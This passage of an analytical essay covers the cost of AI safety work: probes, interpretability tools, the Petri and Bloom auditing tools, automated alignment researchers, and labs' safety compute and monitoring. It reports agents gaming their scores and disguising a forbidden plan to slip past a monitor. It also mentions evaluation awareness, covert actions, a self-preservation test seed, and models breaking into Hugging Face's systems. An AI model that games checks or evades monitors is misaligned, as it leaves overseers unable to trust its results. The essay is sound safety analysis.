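The developer can avoid this risk by refitting the probe, which means running the same 200 examples through the new model and fitting new weights. If each example has 1,000 tokens, this costs about $3 even at $15 per million tokens. Chen and colleagues also moved probes between the two Pythia models with little loss of accuracy, but transfer is only useful if the developer no longer has the examples.

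The labelled examples are therefore the asset, and how long they stay useful depends on the behaviour. Toxic comments can be reused with a new model because they are still toxic. A probe for scheming is harder to maintain because it needs examples of the model itself being deceptive, and an older model's deceptions may involve different activations from a new one's. Such examples also become scarce as training improves. After OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming training, o3 took covert actions in only 0.4% of tests, so a developer would need about 25,000 attempts to collect 100 positive examples.

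### Tools that put activations into words

Two methods from 2026 describe activations directly in words, without a dictionary of features. In July, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one of them, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how each activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. This identifies concepts the model is ready to put into words, even if it never does.

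These concepts seem to matter for Claude's reasoning. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in this way, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked such representations, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more advanced abilities.

The measured effects depend on a model's weights, so a developer has to measure them again for each new model. But the developer doesn't have to train a dictionary and probably has little to label, because the results are already words. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method isn't limited to Claude. However, Anthropic says that most of what a model does, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve these representations. So the lens might reveal a plan the model is thinking through but miss a harmful habit.

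The other method, the natural-language autoencoder, replaces the list of features with a written description. One trained component describes an activation in text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Both components have to be trained for a particular model, but Kim and colleagues reused a pair made for Qwen2.5-7B by translating other models' activations into Qwen's. A classifier was right 95% of the time for Qwen itself and 85% for OLMo when identifying which of the nine subjects or behaviours a description referred to, so OLMo's descriptions lost some information but were still useful.

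### What a developer can keep

| Part | What a new model requires | How firm the judgement is |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and methods | Adaptation, perhaps 10–30% of the original work | Weak: Google DeepMind kept most of its method for Gemma 3, but the percentage is a guess |
| Autoencoders, same pretraining | Fine-tuning, with under 1% of the original tokens in one test | Moderate: it worked for several models but failed for one |
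| Autoencoders, new pretraining | Close to 100% of the training, or a small adapter if the models are compatible | Moderate for small models, unknown for frontier ones |
| Feature labels | All of them, unless the developer uses a shared dictionary | Weak: one study, in which few labels were clear |
| Labelled examples for probes | Few changes, except where the model's own behaviour provides the examples | Moderate: the exception is an inference |
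| Fitted probes | Refitting, for a few dollars | Firm |
| Jacobian lens | New measurements | Moderate: this follows from the method, but the cost is unclear |

A laboratory may also replace a method while its tools still work. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, though it still released the new set. If laboratories move to other methods, their autoencoder code and feature labels will lose much of their value, even where they transfer perfectly. Labelled examples are a safer investment because a developer can use them to fit a probe or check whatever method comes next.

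## Rebuilding safety assets with AI labour

Most safety assets are expensive to replace because people have to write the tasks, read the transcripts and try out fixes. If AI models can do that work, a developer could discard its old test suite with every generation and still spend very little. Even a replacement fraction *r* of 1 in the formula would then have little effect on the safety share, because rebuilding would start from a much lower cost. That cost may grow at a different rate afterwards, since the developer would be paying mainly for computing power instead of wages.

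Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Anthropic sells the models that do the work, so it has an interest in the results.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool in which one AI model audits another. A person writes short instructions, called a seed. One seed has the auditor pose as a hospital administrator and plant a memo revealing that the hospital shuts down AI systems that favour expensive treatments. The auditor then invents the patient files, tools and user's messages, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception of users and self-preservation.

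*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) describes a related tool that measures how often a model shows a given behaviour. From a description of the behaviour, AI models invent scenarios, act them out with the target model and score the results. Each run produces new scenarios, and Gupta and colleagues expect researchers to regenerate suites with more complex and realistic scenarios as models improve. This would directly address the ageing of evaluation tasks.

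| | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| People write once | Seeds, scoring dimensions and the auditor's general instructions | A description of the behaviour, settings and sometimes example transcripts |
| AI models generate for each target | Simulated users, files and tools, then scores | Scenarios, conversations, scores and a summary |
| How the developers checked it | Compared five judge models and repeated some scores | Labelled 40 transcripts by hand and tested ten deliberately altered models |

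The human-written part seems to last. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* puts the collection at over 170 seeds, up from 111 at launch. The tools also save time. Anthropic used Petri to recreate in about 15 minutes an experiment that originally took more than an afternoon to build, and Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to produce tests of four behaviours and run them on 16 models.

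The checks were encouraging but small. On the 40 hand-labelled transcripts, scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, correlated at 0.86 with the human scores. Gupta and colleagues also instructed ten models to each adopt a quirk, such as flattery, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the unaltered versions. The tenth quirk was self-promotion, which the unaltered model already showed about as often. A quirk that a model was told to display is probably easier to find than a goal it has reason to hide.

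The choice of auditor and judge also affects the results. GPT-5 seemed to judge OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges, which is a concern for any developer that audits a new model with its predecessor. For one quirk in Bloom, GPT-5 as auditor found a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale, while other auditors found about six. A developer that upgrades its auditor must therefore retest older models before comparing scores.

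Anthropic found in October 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so people still had to write the seeds. Models have improved a lot since then, so this limit may have weakened. Evaluation awareness may be harder to fix. Petri's simulated users used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people did, and Gupta and colleagues saw high rates of evaluation awareness in newer Claude models.

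### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Problems found in an audit still have to be fixed. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) reported that an AI agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak by fine-tuning a model with very little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the idea on ten alignment failures.

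| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false |
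| Hallucination | Makes claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information inappropriately |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of success instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that still had plenty of room to improve. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five automated alignment researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and repeated the same cycle:

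1. The agent read the survey and the other agents' results, then chose a method and described it in a short paper.
2. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program tested the result and posted the score for all five agents to see.

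The score for each benchmark is the share of the remaining gap that training closes:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

For example, raising a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80% of one gap and 20% of another scores 40%, and one that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

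According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. But scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Because the samples were small, the capability check could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. In Leike's terms, the agents may have cut the development tax partly by accepting a performance tax.

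In a test closer to what a laboratory would need, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising its score on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65%, and Anthropic's own training has to cover far more than ten failures.

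### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each participant had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved every benchmark, but a few rounds of testing might have fixed some of those ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison and note that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better. Anthropic's summary contrasts the 85% of the deception gap closed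 by the agents with 20% by people, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best of them.

A second experiment better tests whether the agents need human ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well.

### What the search costs

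Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the human researchers. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 methods for half an hour each would add $150 at $2 per chip-hour, and testing them would add perhaps a few hundred dollars. The total is not much more than the $1,200 cost of one researcher for eight hours.

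An earlier study suggests a higher cost. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning four methods, the best of which closed 23%. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour including computing. At that rate, the search for one fix in the later study would cost about $5,300, and all ten searches would cost about $53,000, or about 0.005% of a $1 billion training run.

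These prices are for small models. Wen and colleagues also tested one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. A developer may therefore have to repeat the search on its newest model, where every trial costs more.

### Leike's calculation

An AI system that does alignment research may itself carry a performance tax, meaning it needs more computing power to do the same research. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that even a very high tax could be acceptable here because the system isn't competing for customers.

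In the first, every new generation of models needs a fixed amount of alignment work. Suppose that without any tax this work would cost 1% of the new model's development. A tax of 1,000% adds ten times that amount, so the total is

1% + 10 × 1% = 11%.

The 1% is only illustrative. If the work stays the same size while development costs quadruple, its share of the next model's development cost falls from 1% to 0.25% without the tax, and from 11% to 2.75% with it. Leike warns that this works only if the next generation's tax isn't much higher, because the taxes could otherwise compound. Here the tax makes the work 11 times as expensive. If that multiple quadrupled with each generation, to 44 and then 176, it would cancel out the growth in the budget and the share would stay at 11%.

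In the second scenario, the fixed amount of work is the one-time search for an indefinitely scalable solution. The outcome then depends only on whether humanity can raise enough money in time. If the search would cost $1 billion before tax, a 1,000% tax raises the cost to $11 billion. That changes the outcome if the world can raise only $5 billion, but not if it can raise $50 billion. Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers.

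### Work that grows with the budget

Both scenarios assume a fixed amount of work. But once computing power can replace researchers, a developer can buy almost any amount of safety work. When Anthropic first tested Petri, it ran each of the 111 seeds five times per model rather than once, with a different auditor each time, and had five judges score every transcript. It did this to average out the auditors' and judges' biases, and the result was 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores per model. A laboratory could also reserve a percentage of its computing for automated safety research. Its safety share would then stay constant, and it would get more research for its money every year.

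Some of the growth may be unavoidable. The trials on Opus 4.8 probably used little compute relative to training the model. If each example had 2,000 tokens, training on 2,400 of them 50 times would take 240 million tokens, or 0.0024% of a pretraining run on 10 trillion tokens. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures will appear only when agents work for days at a time, and that researchers will therefore need many long runs to see whether a fix has worked. If each trial took 0.1% of the training budget, 150 trials would take 15%. This spending would grow in proportion to the training budget, and cheaper research labour would not reduce it.

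### Checking the output

The agents in both studies sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but the monitor was the same model as the agents, and it relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning. In Wen and colleagues' earlier study, agents worked out the right answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The team had not predicted any of the tricks its agents used.

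Human review could cost more than the research. If a person spent 15 minutes on each of the 1,601 short papers, the reading would take about 400 hours and cost $60,000 at $150 an hour, which is more than the higher estimate for the agents. Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, when it produced training environments faster than it could check them. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods currently takes them far less time than inventing such methods would, but they expect to encounter ideas that are harder to verify.

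Suppose that rebuilding a laboratory's safety assets costs $10 million, and AI can do 90% of the work at $4 for every $150 that human labour would cost. The automated part then costs $240,000 and the human part still costs $1 million, so the total falls to about an eighth of the original. This one-time saving leaves human work at about 80% of the bill, so if the amount of human checking doubles with each generation, the total nearly doubles too.

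Chen and colleagues consider this work comparatively safe to automate because people can rely on benchmarks for the ten failures. They cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated research is more dangerous where success depends on human judgement, because mistakes can pass unnoticed. Scheming is one such case, since a schemer would also do well on the benchmark. The paper's current title reflects this limit by claiming success only for "well-characterized" failures, whereas an earlier version was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

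### Which research AI speeds up first

Even if AI labour makes safety assets cheap to rebuild, the rebuilding can come too late. Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* that safety techniques might keep up with increasingly complex systems if AI automates safety research early enough relative to capability research. On this view, the outcome depends on which speeds up first, and the share of its budget that a laboratory spends on safety is a poor guide to that.

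Suppose a new generation arrives every 12 months and rebuilding the safety assets takes three months, the same time OpenAI's alignment pipeline took after InstructGPT. If AI makes capability research ten times faster and safety work three times faster, a new generation arrives about every five weeks and the rebuild takes about a month, so it finishes just before the next generation. If safety work only doubles in speed, the rebuild takes six weeks and isn't finished when the next generation arrives.

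Chen and colleagues suspect that capability research has the advantage because feedback on it is easier to get. Their results show that some safety work also gets quick feedback, but that work addresses failures researchers already know how to measure. Leike writes that if alignment can't keep up, developers would have to slow or pause AI progress, which he considers a very difficult coordination problem.

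## What laboratories report spending on safety

If safety work were mainly assets that a developer buys once, safety's share of spending at a fast-growing laboratory should fall from year to year. Checking this requires at least two measurements made in the same way, and no laboratory has published them. The closest evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives a snapshot of how the company divided its research computing. The other public evidence is a pledge that OpenAI abandoned and the reported cost of one monitoring system.

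### One week at Anthropic

According to Aditya Soni of Reuters, safety work took up roughly 6% of Anthropic's research computing, and 12% of the part used for research that AI itself carried out. The figures come from a sample week, July 13 to 20, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work.

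If work advances safety and capability equally, Anthropic counts it as capability work. For example, training a coding agent to follow instructions more closely might make it more useful and also less likely to delete protected files. If Anthropic judged the two benefits equal, it would count the whole run as capability work. The 6% also excludes computing for safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous use or behaviour. Anthropic therefore calls its figures conservative, and a broader definition would give a higher share. But the figures still depend on Anthropic's judgment of which projects mainly served safety, and interpretability research, for instance, can also help a company train better models.

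The 12% allows a small deduction. Let *a* be the part of R&D computing that goes to AI-led work, and assume that the 6% covers both AI-led work and the rest. The safety share of the rest is then

(6% − 12% × *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*).

The safety share of the work that wasn't AI-led can't be negative, so AI-led work used at most half of the R&D computing that week. If it used a quarter, AI-led safety work took 3% of all R&D computing, and safety took 4% of the computing used for other work. If AI-led work then grew to half of the total, the overall safety share would rise from 6% to 8%, even if Anthropic kept the same safety share within each kind of work. Large training runs might explain why the two shares differ, since they use a lot of computing, mostly serve capabilities and may still be led by people.

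One week may also be unrepresentative. Suppose safety uses 6 units of computing and capability research uses 94, including 47 for a training run. When that run ends, the safety share rises from 6% to 11% until the next run starts, although nobody is doing any more safety work.

The 6% figure is easy to misread because it is a share of Anthropic's research computing, not of all its computing. If research takes about two-thirds of the total, as the IPO filing suggests, safety research takes about 4% of it. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report by Ghaffary, omits this distinction and says that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work.

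Outsiders may soon be able to check such numbers. Anthropic wrote in the September post that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company also promised to let independent evaluators monitor the figures from inside, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators.

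### A rough estimate in dollars

Anthropic's draft prospectus gives no total for spending on safety research. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic tells investors only that the returns on safety investments are unclear and that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers.

Tom's Hardware derived a figure of at least $5.9 billion for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Applying the 6% to that figure gives a rough estimate of $355 million for the half-year, or $710 million a year. Anthropic's total compute bill for 2023, including serving customers, was $433 million.

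The two numbers in this multiplication don't quite belong together:

| Mismatch | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| The $5.9 billion includes Anthropic's everyday use of Claude, some of which isn't R&D | Too high |
| The $5.9 billion is a minimum | Too low |
| The 6% excludes safety classifiers and work that serves both aims equally | Too low |
| The 6% comes from July, and the $5.9 billion from January to June | Unknown |
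| Chips differ in price, so 6% of the computing may not be 6% of the cost | Unknown |

Even so, spending on safety computing has almost certainly grown in dollars. The estimate would fall to $433 million a year only if about 40% of the $5.9 billion were something other than R&D, and Anthropic can't have spent its whole 2023 compute bill on safety.

The 2026 figures are equally consistent with safety's share having stayed the same since 2023 and with its having fallen. Suppose two-thirds of the 2023 bill, or about $290 million, went to research. If 6% of that went to safety, safety spending has since risen about fortyfold, from $17 million, and its share hasn't changed. If 20% did, safety spending has risen about twelvefold, from $58 million, and its share has fallen by more than two-thirds.

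The estimate suggests that Anthropic spends far more on safety computing than a modest set of reusable assets would cost. A $50 million programme would be at most 0.4% of the same research budget, and the reported share is about fourteen times that. The difference is probably largely experiments, which a laboratory can expand whenever it has more chips. The growth in safety spending therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had to spend more to keep its models equally safe.

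Computing is also only part of the cost. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing than frontier training, so the 6% doesn't represent the company's whole safety effort. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes from the public filing that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. As a purely hypothetical example, if one in twenty worked on safety and each cost $1 million a year, wages would add $265 million to the $710 million.

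### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time. The team aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people.

The words "secured to date" made the pledge a fixed amount of compute, not a fixed proportion. If OpenAI had permanently reserved a fifth of its 2023 capacity, and its total capacity had then tripled each year, roughly in line with its compute spending, the team's share would have fallen to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still had a smaller safety share than the one Anthropic reports.

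The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it soon after Sutskever quit in May 2024, as OODA Loop's *the two people shaping the future of openais research* mentions. Leike resigned the same week and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI seems not to have published how much the team received.

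*OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, a Decoder article about a New Yorker profile of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, reports that the company disbanded several safety-focused teams and allegedly scaled back safety measures. Researchers from a disbanded team may continue their work in another department, but a reorganization can also hide a real cut. The size of a laboratory's safety teams is therefore a poor substitute for a spending figure.

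In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for companies to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's annualized research computing would be about $4 billion, more than five times the $710 million estimate. The comparison is loose because an R&D budget includes wages as well as computing, and "ethical use" covers more than Anthropic counted.

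### What monitoring costs

OpenAI has published one actual cost for a safety measure. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it won't pass this on to customers.

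For every $100 of computing under this system, OpenAI spends another $20 on monitoring, or 17% of the combined cost. The effect on OpenAI's whole budget depends on how much work the system covers. The company expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If a tenth of that needed monitoring for a full year, monitoring would cost about $1 billion, more than the estimate for all of Anthropic's safety research computing.

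The monitor is the clearest reported example of a proportional cost because it has to run on all the work it covers. A smaller or more efficient monitor could reduce the 20%. OpenAI might also extend the system to less risky work, which would raise its total cost even if the percentage fell.

Anthropic's monitoring has a similar running cost and a much smaller cost for human review. Soni reports that Anthropic's software screens every action of the company's internal research and engineering agents before they carry it out. It screened more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. IT之家 reports that other software reads agents' transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further checks, and that the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

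If each of those 50 took an hour at $150, human review would cost only $7,500 a week. If Anthropic kept the number at 50 while its agents did four times as much work, that cost would shrink as a share of the budget, like the cost of a fixed asset. But the proportion of flagged transcripts that reviewers saw would fall by three quarters, so some of the saving might come from checking less thoroughly.

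### Rules for counting safety compute

Comparisons between laboratories, or between years, need a common way of counting. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose one that would work as follows:

1. The company logs all its computing. For a research job, the log records the chip-hours, the person responsible, and the code and data.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work, and the company estimates how much computing was idle.
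3. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The proposal aims to slow AI development by limiting the computing that companies use to improve capabilities, but the same records would also show how much goes to safety. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with invented numbers for one company. Capability research takes 64% of its computing, non-capability research 4%, and classifiers that check for misuse 4%, while customers and idle chips account for most of the rest. Non-capability research is 5.9% of research computing (4 ÷ 68), and counting the classifiers as safety raises the safety share of all computing from 4% to 8%. A company with these numbers could truthfully publish 4%, 5.9% or 8% as its safety share.

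Dean and Larsen also distinguish safety work from capability work differently than Anthropic does. They count anything that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it mainly serves safety. Suppose that out of 100 units of research computing, 4 go to projects that help only safety, 3 to projects that mainly help safety but also improve capabilities, 5 to projects that help both equally, and 88 to capabilities alone. Dean and Larsen would count only the first 4 units as safety work.

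| Rule | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Count everything that helps safety | 12% |
| Count work that helps safety more than capabilities (Anthropic's rule, as Soni describes it) | 7% |
| Count only work that doesn't help capabilities (Dean and Larsen) | 4% |

Under Dean and Larsen's rule, all of InstructGPT's training, which OpenAI counted as alignment, would be capability work.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue for a strict rule. They would rather label harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else, because a company under a limit has a reason to relabel its projects. They also consider it unimportant how the rule treats activities that need little computing. Both choices make sense for slowing AI down, but a strict rule underestimates safety effort and barely counts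 useful work that needs little computing, such as writing a specification or labelling examples for a probe.

The random sample of projects would be a reasonable check on relabelling. Dean and Larsen would choose projects with probability proportional to the computing they use. If a tenth of the computing labelled as non-capability work was really capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If a fiftieth was mislabelled, the chance would be 45%. Both figures assume that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

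Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method would work against companies determined to cheat, for instance by using computing outside the logged systems. They believe stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all computing, that margin is larger than the entire 4% for non-capability research in their example. It might be accurate enough to enforce a limit on capability research, but not to show whether a 4% safety share had risen or fallen. In a blog post about the proposal, Larsen and Dean say they published it quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

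### Pauses and delays

Some of the largest safety costs of 2026 may not appear in any count of safety compute. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it hurt its competitive position by suspending the training and evaluation of its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. The same article reports that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, which the company says is unrelated to any safety incident. Such delays fall under Leike's time-to-deployment tax, and they cost more as the revenue from each new model grows.

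A pause in capability work can raise the share of spending that a laboratory reports for safety, even if it does no extra safety research. This could have happened when Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026, unless other capability work used the freed chips.

How much revenue laboratories have given up for safety is disputed. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company understates in its filing how willing it is to make real sacrifices for safety, although a company seeking investors has an obvious reason to do that. There is no agreed estimate of what a delay costs, because nobody knows what the laboratory would have earned without it.

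### What a series would need

Soni reports that Anthropic intends to publish its measures regularly, so a second figure may follow. For now, outsiders depend on what *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", a remark about evidence on the automation of AI research in general. OpenAI's 20% for monitoring can't serve as a second figure because it is an addition to the cost of some of the company's work, whereas Anthropic's 6% is a share of all its research computing.

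A useful series would cover periods longer than a week, keep the same counting rule and report the amount of computing as well as the share. The amount matters because the share alone can greatly exaggerate an increase in safety research, as Dean and Larsen's example shows. In a second version of the example, the company limits its capability research to 19% of all computing and raises non-capability research from 4% to 11%. The safety share of research computing rises more than sixfold, from 5.9% to 37%, although the amount of safety research less than triples.

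Even if laboratories reported their safety spending consistently, the figures would measure only what they put in. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that also cover results, including whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. If safety research became ten times more productive, a laboratory could halve its safety share and still make five times as much progress. A steady 6% share would produce a tenth of the progress if the problems became ten times harder.
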